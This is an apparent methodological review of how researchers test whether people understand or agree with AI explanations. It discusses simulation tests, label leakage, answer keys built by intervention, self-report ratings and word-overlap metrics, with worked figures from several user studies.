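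This arithmetic assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the model's. If both tend to misclassify the same blurry photographs, balancing works less well. In the extreme case, where the model gets every photograph wrong that people do, people who just name the animal match the model on 95% of ordinary items and still on 75% of balanced ones. A round without explanations is therefore necessary even with balanced items.

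Balancing also changes what the score means. Someone who correctly predicts the model on 70% of its successes and 40% of its errors scores 55% on a balanced test, but would score 67% in ordinary use, where the model is right nine times in ten. A paper should report the two accuracies separately so that readers can calculate both scores.

Another solution is to pick a task that people are bad at. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used models that detect fake hotel reviews, a task on which people are only about 60% accurate. A participant who ignores the explanations and judges the reviews directly would match a 90% accurate model on 58% of them (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40). However, results from a task on which people have few ideas of their own may not apply to radiologists or loan officers, who have many ideas about their work.

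#### Label leakage

An explanation can also reveal the output that people are supposed to predict, which researchers call label leakage. If a test application comes with the explanation "refused because of postcode", everybody will predict a refusal, and they would do so whatever reason it gave. Less obvious forms are common. Hase and Bansal point out that a LIME explanation comes with a predicted probability that practically reveals the output. The reasoning text of a language model often ends with the answer.

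This is why Hase and Bansal withheld explanations during the forward simulation test. Participants saw explanations only for the learning examples and had to apply what they had learned to new inputs. Three earlier studies that Hase and Bansal cite had used the same inputs for the explanations and the test.

Counterfactual simulation avoids the problem differently. The explanation can stay on the screen because it reveals only the output for the original input, which participants already know. They have to predict whether altering the input changes the output. But the test works only if the output changes often enough. If it changes for only one in five altered inputs, a participant who always repeats the original output scores 80%. Hase and Bansal selected altered inputs so that the output stayed the same half the time, which lowers the score for always repeating it to 50%.

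In counterfactual simulation, participants can see an explanation while they apply it to a case much like the one it explains. In forward simulation, they have to learn something general from a handful of explanations and remember it. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned, so a low score in forward simulation may be due to poor memory. Arora and colleagues reduced this problem by giving one test review after every two training reviews.

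### The first controlled results

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two models. One judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on a table of facts about him or her. Besides LIME, the explanations were:

- Anchor, a short rule that nearly guarantees the output, such as the presence of one word
- Prototype, the most similar case that the model has learned, with the features that make it similar
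- Decision boundary, a series of small edits that ends with a different output
- Composite, a combination of all four

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came back for a second combination of data and method, and together they gave 2,166 responses. The table shows the gains in percentage points, grouped once by type of data and once by type of test:

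| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after correcting for the ten comparisons in its grouping. Most of the other 18 results had a margin of error of about ten points either way, so they don't show that the explanations were useless. LIME's gain of 1.0 on film reviews, for example, is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11. The average gain was positive for all five explanations in counterfactual simulation, but negative for three of them in forward simulation. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype explanations may help only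 when people can look at them next to the input.

One test item shows what an explanation has to contain for counterfactual simulation. The model had rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and "has" with "looks". LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which the edit left unchanged, so a reader could infer that the output would not change. Among people with LIME or Prototype explanations, correct predictions rose from three out of six to five out of six.

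The other item began as "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", also rated positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the output became negative. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the output would almost certainly be positive as long as that word was there. An explanation like this can be accurate and still not help people predict the output when the word is missing. Only 7 of 13 predictions on this item were correct after people had seen explanations.

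Arora and colleagues ran a larger study with 173 people from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, about 25 per group. Each person spent 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They guessed whether the model would label a review genuine or fake, then edited it to lower the model's confidence in its output, which updated on screen as they typed. During training, most groups also saw highlighted words.

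One model was linear, meaning that it gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Many researchers regard such models as inherently interpretable, but people who saw the model's actual weights predicted its output about as accurately as people who saw none (54.5% and 53.1%). For the other model, a neural network called BERT, the group without explanations scored 57.1%, and the four groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%. None of the differences was significant.

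This result is striking because the weights of a linear model are as faithful as an explanation can be. But a hotel review contains a hundred or more words, and nobody can add up that many weights from memory. Arora and colleagues cite a study of property valuations in which people could predict a linear model with two features but not one with eight. Arora and colleagues also include guesses from the training phase in their accuracy figures. In that phase, people saw each explanation only after guessing, so they made their earliest guesses having seen few explanations or none. Including these guesses would make any gain from learning look smaller.

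The results of the editing task were different. One group working with BERT saw highlights from a linear model trained to imitate it, along with 20 words typical of each class. In the test, without these aids, they changed the model's output in 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group that had received no explanations. Yet their prediction accuracy was 55.7%, the lowest of the five BERT groups. They had learned which words push the model toward each class, but they couldn't tell how all the words in a review would add up. Prediction accuracy alone would not have shown that they had learned anything from the explanation.

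### When a language model explains its own answers

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which often contain a general claim. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply counterfactual simulation to such explanations. In one of its examples, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Muslim countries do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer yes for pork belly too, but it answered no.

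For each explanation, language models wrote about ten related yes-or-no questions. Participants then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each. Chen and colleagues computed two scores from the questions for which it implied one:

precision = the share of these questions on which the implied answer matched the model's

generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of these questions

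The second score is included because an explanation can be precise by being narrow. For example, "Muslims do not eat pork" applies to fewer kinds of question than "humans do not eat meat".

The task was hard to define. In one example, a model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some participants thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because it shows that the model compares lifespans, while others thought it didn't because it doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Participants were therefore told to treat the task as one of logic, to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant, and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. They had to answer at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in an entrance exam, and three of them judged each question, but their agreement was still only moderate.

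On StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision averaged about 80% for explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision was no higher for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written after it. In a check on the method, precision fell from 83% to 38% when the model had to justify the answer it had not chosen, so the measure does respond to bad explanations. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01).

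These percentages don't show how much the explanations improved people's predictions, because there was no round without explanations. They also leave out the questions for which the explanation implied no answer, about 41% of the total. When those are included, the explanation implied the right answer to about 47% of the related questions.

The instruction to follow the explanation also changes what the test measures. A participant who suspects that GPT-4 will answer no to the pork belly question must still predict yes, because the explanation implies it. The test therefore measures whether the model behaves as its explanation implies, which is close to faithfulness, rather than how well people predict the model when they are free to doubt the explanation.

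#### Changing the question in seven ways

Hong and Roth added the missing round and asked whether the result depends on how the experimenter changes the question. They took 50 StrategyQA questions with GPT-4's answers and paired each with seven altered questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 wrote one each. The other four followed fixed recipes, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation:

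- Reversed condition: for a question about whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins, "If Dustin Hoffman's Oscars were modified to meet" the specifications of pins, could they?
- Added context: "Is this animal a good pet?" gains the information that the animal is a large wild tiger.
- Substituted term: "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car.
- Changed quantifier: "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

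The participants were 28 volunteers, all students or doctoral researchers, and most of them used language models regularly. In the first phase they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the altered question. They rated their confidence, predicted yes or no, and wrote a sentence or two on how they had decided. In the second phase they did the same with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer in view. Each row of the table covers 100 questions:

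| Altered question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reversed condition | 36% | 40% | 4 |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | 6 |
| Substituted term | 76% | 80% | 4 |
| Changed quantifier | 82% | 84% | 2 |

Overall, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth call the improvement modest, but even that may overstate it, since it amounts to about 15 more correct answers out of 700, from people seeing the same questions for the second time. They acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects well. The explanations raised people's confidence in their predictions much more, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

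The type of change to the question affected people's accuracy more than the explanation did. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82%, partly because some changes alter the answer less often than others. Hong and Roth found that adding context, substituting a term or changing a quantifier altered the answer 35% to 40% of the time, so someone who always repeated the original answer would be right 60% to 65% of the time. The other four kinds of change altered it about half the time. When the question reversed a condition, people did worse than chance, perhaps because they expected the model to reverse its answer every time. A study using only added context could have reported that explanations raised accuracy by six points, while one using only GPT-3.5's questions could have reported a loss.

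Participants' written reasons show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion people could apply to the altered question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant inferred that the model would not consider lunch guaranteed for everyone. When the altered question introduced a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, people had to guess. Some explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a clue to the model's answer about police officers and abandoned a correct first guess.

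One line of the instructions may itself have caused errors, because it described the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question when it was the reasoning for the original question. A participant who took this literally could have copied the answer from the end of the explanation, "So the answer is no."

#### Model judges and the pull of the first answer

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and explanations improved their accuracy far more than people's. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5, improved by about 30 points on average and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. These gains are not comparable with the human ones, because the judges were allowed to answer that they could not tell, which counted as an error, whereas people always had to choose. In one typical condition, the weaker judge made a prediction for 57% of questions without an explanation,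 and 84% of those predictions were right. With an explanation, it made a prediction for 91% of questions, and 88% were right. Its accuracy over all questions rose by 33 points, mostly because it answered more of them. If it had tossed a coin for the rest, the gain would have been about 16 points.

Hong and Roth also used the judges to study anchoring, here the tendency to predict that the model will repeat its first answer on the altered question. Anchoring mostly decreased with GPT-4's explanations. It fell most, by 20 to 30 points, when GPT-4's first answer was wrong and a language model had written the question. With Llama-3.3's after-the-answer explanations, however, the stronger judge repeated wrong first answers slightly more often for five of the seven kinds of question. Hong and Roth did not measure anchoring in their human participants.

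Less anchoring to wrong answers is not necessarily an improvement in a simulation task, although they treat it as one. The judge has to predict the model's next answer, and a model that has made a mistake once may well repeat it on a similar question. A judge that moves away from a wrong answer could be solving the task instead of predicting the model. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to check whether anchoring decreased specifically on the questions where the model's answer changed.

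### What a good score shows

A high score with a clear gain shows that people can predict the model on inputs like those in the test, and that something in the explanations helped them, though it may not have been information about the model.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, demonstrate the problem, although with a language model as the predictor and no human participants. They compared feature attributions put into words with explanations that the models had written themselves. The task was to answer questions about a short passage, and the judge had to predict a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table gives the range of gains across three models, measured by how often the judge's prediction matched the model's answer exactly:

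| Explanation shown to the judge | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| A language model's fluent rewording of the attribution | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Reasoning text seems to be the best explanation by a wide margin, but much of its benefit may not come from information about the model being predicted. When the researchers gave the judge Llama's reasoning text, predictions of Llama improved by 24.0 points, and predictions of the two other models improved by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the gain came without any information specific to the model being predicted. The text presumably helped the judge work out what the passage said, and all three models tended to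 answer accordingly. This is the task-solving problem again, but subtracting the score without explanations does not remove it here, because the explanation itself helps the predictor solve the task.

Language models that stand in for participants may take shortcuts that people would not, so the proportion could differ in a human study. The same control would be easy to use with people. Both groups predict the same model, but one sees that model's explanations while the other sees explanations of the same inputs from a different model with similar accuracy. Only the difference in how well the two groups predict can be attributed to understanding that particular model.

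People can also predict well from a false belief about the model. In the loan example, someone who believed the explanation "low income" could predict 80 of 100 decisions correctly. A test made up of the other 20 would distinguish that person, who would get them all wrong, from someone who understood the postcode rule and would get them all right. A random sample of applicants would contain few such cases, so the experimenter has to think of the likely shortcuts in advance and choose cases where they give wrong predictions.

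This works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. In Baer and colleagues' study, some people predicted the model well but could not name the rule. Whatever they relied on worked on the test charts, but it might fail on charts of a different kind.

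## Testing understanding by asking people what the model did, or how well they understand it

A prediction test shows what people expect a model to do, and the experimenter has to infer their beliefs about the model from that. Asking them is more direct. If a model refused a woman's loan application, the experimenter could ask her which part of the application led to the refusal and check her answer. The experimenter could also ask her to rate how well she understands the refusal, which is quicker but gives the experimenter nothing to check. Papers report both as measures of understanding, and the two can give different results.

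### Making an answer key

| Question for the participant | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which part of this application led to the refusal? | Change one part at a time and rerun the model |
| Which earlier sentence of the reasoning text led to this one? | Delete one earlier sentence at a time and have the model continue again |
| What rule does the model follow? | The rule itself, if the experimenter invented the model or can read it |
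| Would a higher income have helped, or does the explanation not tell you? | The content of the explanation |

The first two keys come from intervening on the model, which means changing something and seeing whether the output changes. The model approved the refused woman when the analyst changed her postcode but not when he doubled her income, so "postcode" is the right answer and "income" is a fair wrong option. The changes have to be large enough to matter, since a 1% rise in income would prove very little.

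Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that are each enough to produce the same decision. Suppose the model refuses everyone from the postcode and everyone who has missed payments, and an applicant meets both conditions. If the analyst changes either one alone, the model still refuses her, so the analyst would mark both as irrelevant in the key. Changing inputs in pairs reveals the problem. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, which is few enough to test on a loan model.

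The answer key should come from the model, not the explanation, unless the study is only about reading the explanation. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, tested whether interactive charts help people follow long reasoning texts. One question asked what percentage of a text the model had spent checking its answer. Somebody who gets this right has followed the text but may still know nothing about the computation behind it, and Felder and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The charts also displayed the percentage, which is another form of label leakage, so the median error was predictably lower with either chart (0.3 percentage points) than with plain text (14.6).

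### Which sentence led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences of a reasoning text influenced later ones. They took 15 school maths problems, had two models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3) solve each, and split the 30 reasoning texts into sentences. Then they built the key:

1. Pick a target sentence.
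2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave the others in place.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again.
4. If its meaning has changed, the target depends on the deleted sentence.
5. Put the sentence back and repeat with another.

This method can't test the sentence directly before the target, because the model would write the deleted sentence again. Levy and colleagues also made the models always choose the most probable continuation, so random variation couldn't cause a difference. Another language model rated on a ten-point scale how similar the old and new targets were. A rating of 2 or lower counted as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and they left out ratings in between. They checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes.

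Each question showed the maths problem and the text up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked as options. Deleting one of them would change the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were deleted.

The three wrong options were picked at random from the sentences whose deletion had made no difference, so the same deletion test determined both the right and wrong options. The options appeared in the order of the text, and the right one came first, second, third or fourth about equally often, so a person who always chose the option nearest the target would score about 25%. But if most dependencies in ordinary reasoning texts are between neighbouring sentences, choosing the nearest one is a sensible habit that does no better than chance on this test.

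In one question, a shop sells every second glass at a discount and the model works out the price of 16 glasses. It gets $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" At least half the participants thought that question depended on the sentence that calculates the discounted price. The correct answer was the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model would have gone straight to stating the total.

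The 80 participants came from Prolific and had at least a bachelor's degree. They answered 50 questions each, could earn a bonus for a good score, and spent about 52 seconds per question. They got 29.0% right, and the best of them got 48%. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question made a noticeable difference. Since people who guess get 25%, it helps to correct for guessing:

share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.29 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.05

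The participants did about as well as people who know the answer to one question in twenty and guess the rest.

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same option. That option was right on 10 of the 25 (40%) and wrong on the other 15, so an experimenter can't use the most popular answer as the answer key. (The abstract has 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, so it's unclear whether the majority does better than chance.

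Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek's texts and 20.9% for Qwen's. Qwen's figure is below chance, so something in its texts drew people towards the wrong sentences. It is less certain that Qwen's texts are harder to follow in general, because each model had only about 25 questions and the statistical test allowed for differences between participants but not between questions.

### Does deleting a sentence show what the model used?

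Deletion captures only one kind of dependence, and a reader might reasonably have another in mind. One problem says that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target sentence was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." The most popular answer was the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep. This was wrong under the answer key because the text repeats the fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. The right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The calculation needs both facts, so people who chose the popular answer had correctly identified something it uses, but not the sentence whose deletion matters. The same problem arises with the applicant who met two conditions for refusal.

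Always choosing the most probable continuation can also make the key record a small effect and miss a large one. Suppose a model has two likely continuations and is 51% likely to write "Wait, is that right?" If deleting "Okay, let's see" lowers this to 49%, the target changes and the key records a dependence. But if another deletion lowers a target's probability from 99% to 60%, the target stays the same, so the key records no dependence. An experimenter could instead sample 50 continuations with the sentence and 50 without it, and count how often each target appears.

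The instructions explained that the crucial sentence was the one whose removal would change the target, so the low score is good evidence that people can't predict the effect of a deletion. It is weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that readers form a false picture of how the model reached its answer. Levy and colleagues, who draw that conclusion, acknowledge that each question covers one direct dependence, while real reasoning involves a web of direct and indirect ones.

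A second key would help settle this. To make it, the experimenter could change Seattle's 20 sheep to 30, in both the problem and the text, and see whether the model multiplies 4 by 30. If people scored 29% by the deletion key but 70% by this one, they would know which facts the model uses without knowing what prompts its next sentence.

### What the explanation leaves open

People can also read an explanation correctly and then infer more than it supports. The refused woman can learn from the explanation "postcode" why the model refused her, but not whether it also refuses people with low incomes who live elsewhere. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* by asking 200 participants to judge statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

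The statements were about models that predict a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly faithful, so any misreading was the reader's. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and patient so that they couldn't carry information over:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall
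- a map of how the prediction changes as two of the measurements change
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the prediction
- the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with its weights

Each explanation came with one statement that readers could check against it and one that they couldn't. The bar chart shows whether glucose is the most important measurement. Its bars show how much each measurement matters but not in which direction, so readers can't tell from them whether a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk.

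| Explanation | Correct on what it settled | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from Xuan and colleagues' regression coefficients. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so for three of the four explanations people did worse than chance at noticing what was missing. The two explanations they read most accurately were also the ones they most often read too much into.

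Part of this may be a reluctance to answer "cannot infer", since people expect test questions to have answers. Participants chose it for 1.9 of the eight statements on average, though it was correct for four. But people who guess out of reluctance should be unsure of their answers, and for the bar chart and the model itself, those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". That looks more like misreading than reluctance. An experimenter could check by adding a statement that no explanation of the model could settle, such as one about the patient's favourite food, to see whether participants use "cannot infer" at all.

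The comparison between explanations is less reliable because each explanation needed its own statements, and some statements may have been harder than others. Xuan and colleagues piloted the questions with 12 researchers and 15 people from Prolific to keep the difficulty similar.

### Answers in people's own words

Multiple-choice options give participants ideas they might not have had. An open question, such as "What rule do you think the model follows?", avoids this, but then somebody has to decide which answers are right.

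Felder and colleagues asked their 18 participants to summarise the model's strategy. Two researchers, who didn't know which display each person had used, scored every summary as insufficient (0), partial (1) or complete (2), and settled disagreements by discussion. The median score was 1.5 with either chart and 1.0 with plain text. Blind scoring matters because a researcher who hopes the charts work may read a vague summary more generously if they know its writer used one.

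For the bank's model, the scoring guide might look like this:

- 2 points: the model refuses people who live in the postcode
- 1 point: where the applicant lives is one of several reasons
- 0 points: anything else, including "low income"

It is best to write the scoring guide from pilot study answers, before anyone has seen the answers from the main study. Both coders should score every answer separately and calculate how often they agree before discussing their scores, because discussion tends to bring them closer together.

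The raw percentage of agreement is flattering. Suppose two coders mark 100 answers as right or wrong. They both mark 20 as right and 60 as wrong, and they disagree on the other 20, ten in each direction. They agree on 80%. But each of them marked 30 answers as right, and two people handing out marks at random at that rate would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

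κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

This is only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so the guide probably needs clearer definitions or more examples.

Open questions also underestimate the understanding of people who can use a rule but can't describe it. In Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment, some participants predicted the classifier's output well but then named the wrong pattern.

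### Asking people how well they understand

A self-report is a participant's own rating, usually of how strongly he or she agrees with a statement. Typical statements are:

- "I can predict how the model will behave."
- "The explanation is easy to understand."
- "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion."

Many researchers use or adapt the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a ready-made questionnaire. According to Xuan and colleagues, it includes questions about whether an explanation is understandable and meets the user's needs. People can be satisfied with an explanation they have misread, so anyone who uses the scale to measure understanding needs separate evidence that people who give higher ratings know more about the model.

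People's ratings of their own understanding may be unreliable because people believe they understand things in much more depth than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure that he knows how a zip works until he has to draw one. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Michael Chromik and others that tested for the illusion in people reading feature attributions for single predictions, and found that the readers overestimated how much they had learned from the attributions.

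The analysis in *Explaining Too Much?* (2026) suggests that reasoning texts led people to overestimate their understanding because they found the texts appealing, not because they trusted them more. This fits the idea that people mistake ease of reading for understanding. The paper suggests that interfaces should have users do their own reasoning first.

#### Felt and tested understanding side by side

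Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, measured both in one experiment. Their 271 participants saw a system that picks a restaurant for five friends, one of whom has different tastes from the rest. It followed one of three rules:

- Additive: add up everyone's ratings and take the highest total.
- Least misery: take the restaurant whose lowest rating is the highest.
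- Approval voting: take the restaurant that most people rated above 3 out of 5.

Participants got no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or that sentence with a chart. After six practice rounds, they rated two statements about their understanding, answered six test questions, and rated the statements again. They had to name the system's choice in two of the questions, say which change would alter its choice in another two, and judge whether a given choice was a mistake in the last two.

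Explanations made no significant difference to the test scores or the final ratings. People without one already got about 69% right, perhaps because they could work out the rule from the friends' ratings and the system's earlier choices. The rule itself did affect both measures, but in different ways. People with the least misery rule scored higher on the test than people with approval voting, while people with the additive rule felt they understood more than those with approval voting. A designer looking for the rule that users understand best could therefore choose a different one depending on the measure.

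Ratings also fell after the test. The illusion of explanatory depth would predict this, because trying to use knowledge exposes the gaps in it. To be sure the test caused the fall, the experimenter would need another group that rates the statements twice and does something unrelated in between. Either way, a paper should report whether people rated themselves before or after a test, because the two ratings may not be comparable.

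Averaging the six test questions also hides differences between the kinds of task. Without an explanation, people were right 82% of the time when spotting mistakes, 73% when predicting the choice, and 52% when picking the change that would alter it. Guessing helped most with spotting mistakes, because those questions had two possible answers and the others had at least four. After correcting for guessing, assuming four options for the other questions, the first two scores are both 64% and the third is 36%. Waterschoot and colleagues recommend testing understanding with several kinds of task.

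### When ratings are the right measure

A rating is the right measure for claims about how people feel. If a bank wants to know whether applicants find its refusal letters clear, it should ask them. Ratings are also right for claims about effort, which researchers often measure with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with questions such as how mentally demanding a task was and how frustrated the person felt. Felder and colleagues used it to show that reasoning texts took less effort to follow with one of their charts than as plain text. People took about equally long with both, so measuring time alone would not have shown the difference.

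Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, relied on ratings throughout. They showed people five questions about which events overlapped in time, each with an answer and one of four kinds of reasoning text:

- DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning text
- a summary of it by another model, GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation of the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards
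- a short text that an algorithm put together from the relevant facts

There were 25 people per kind of text, or 100 in total, although the paper's introduction mentions 125. They rated the texts on five-point scales:

| Text | Could follow each step | Helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning text | 3.46 | – | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
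| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Text from the algorithm | 4.84 | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The original text also got the lowest score on the question in the third column. Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 4.84, so they are presumably averages. The differences between the original text and the algorithm's text were large and statistically significant. Yet DeepSeek's original texts, though evidently tiring for people to read, were the best training material for three of the four smaller models the team trained.

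These ratings are convincing evidence about clarity and effort. But they can't support Bhambri and colleagues' description of the results as measuring interpretability, including "predictability" and "faithfulness". For predictability, people rated whether they could anticipate the next steps, but nobody tested whether they could. For faithfulness, they rated whether the text had gaps and whether it matched the facts in the passage, which doesn't show whether it reflects what drove the model's output.

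The third column shows that a rating can measure something very different from what its wording describes. People agreed most strongly that a text had helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion when the text came from the algorithm. The algorithm had assembled those texts from facts in the passage, so they contained no information about how any model had arrived at the answer.

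## Testing whether people agree with an explanation

Unlike understanding, agreement with an explanation has no answer key, because nobody can be wrong about whether they find a reason convincing. The difficulty is knowing what a "yes" refers to, since the three common measures record different things:

| Measure | What people do | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | See an explanation and say how good it is | Acceptance of the explanation |
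| Overlap | Mark their own reasons before seeing any explanation | Similarity between the explanation and human reasons |
| Judging the output | See an explanation and say whether the model's output is right | Belief in the output |

### Rating one explanation at a time

Small changes in wording change what a rating records. Suppose fracture software colours part of a wrist X-ray. People could rate any of these statements:

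- "The wrist is broken."
- "The coloured area is a good reason to think that the wrist is broken."
- "The software called the wrist broken because of the coloured area."

People who agree that the wrist is broken accept the output, whatever they think of the heatmap. They can only guess whether the statement about the software is true, because they can't see whether the heatmap is faithful. Only the statement about a good reason measures agreement with the explanation.

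Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured understanding and agreement separately. Their 286 participants answered everyday questions, such as which season suits a hiker who likes cool weather but is allergic to spring flowers. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on 5 of the 14 main ones. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none. Before answering, they rated two statements: "I understand the reasoning behind the agent's suggestion" and "I agree with the agent's suggestion".

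Across 3,672 pairs of ratings, the correlation between understanding and agreement was .79, so either rating accounts for about 62% of the variation in the other. Some of this correlation probably comes from the questions, so it doesn't show that people hardly distinguish understanding from agreement. If a suggestion was obviously right, people could both follow the explanation and agree with it. If the suggestion was wrong, the explanation argued for a wrong answer, and people may have done neither. Participants who give high ratings to everything also raise the correlation. An experimenter can remove both effects by subtracting each participant's average and each question's average from the ratings before calculating the correlation.

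Some kinds of explanation received similar ratings for understanding but different ratings for agreement. Participants who saw a small flow chart and those who saw a list of feature scores rated their understanding almost equally, at 54.5 and 54.4 on a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement, but they rated their agreement at 48.2 and 33.2. When the assistant was wrong, people with the flow chart still agreed slightly on average (10.8), while people with feature scores disagreed (−13.7). A study that measured only understanding would have missed these differences. Silva and colleagues treat the results as exploratory because each rests on a single question.

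Their agreement statement also concerns the suggestion rather than the explanation. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, with no underlying model for them to be faithful or unfaithful to.

Raters who get no guidance may mark an explanation down for its style. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) provides a scoring guide of eight yes-or-no questions, one of which covers plausibility separately from grammar, word choice and conciseness. When the researchers applied the guide to explanations by language models, the bad ones failed mainly because they were too long. With only an overall verdict of good or bad, a reader might have mistaken those failures for disagreement with the reasons.

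The guide has a drawback as a measure of agreement, because raters stop at the first level that an explanation fails. If an explanation is too wordy, they never judge whether it is plausible, however good its reasons are. To report how often people agree, researchers should ask raters about plausibility for every explanation.

### Overlap with reasons people gave beforehand

Experimenters can also collect people's reasons first and later compare explanations with those reasons. Suppose a model labels this hotel review as negative: "The room smelled of damp and the staff ignored us all week." People who have not seen the explanation mark five words as the reason: "smelled", "damp", "staff", "ignored" and "us". The explanation marks four: "damp", "staff", "ignored" and "week". Three words appear in both sets.

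precision = shared / marked by the explanation = 3/4 = .75

recall = shared / marked by people = 3/5 = .60

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = .90/1.35 ≈ .67

intersection over union = shared / marked by either = 3/6 = .50

F1 and intersection over union always rank explanations of the same text in the same order, but F1 is higher unless the overlap is perfect or zero. A paper that reports an "overlap of .67" therefore has to state which measure it used.

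Precision and recall compare a heatmap with what people marked. Soundness and completeness are calculated in the same way, but they compare the heatmap with the region that determined the output, so a heatmap can score well on one pair of measures and badly on the other.

To apply these formulas to a feature attribution, the experimenter must choose a cutoff weight above which a word counts as marked. Suppose the weights are .4 for "ignored", .3 for "damp", .2 for "staff" and .1 for "week". A cutoff of .15 removes "week", which raises precision to 1.00 and intersection over union to .60, although the explanation hasn't changed.

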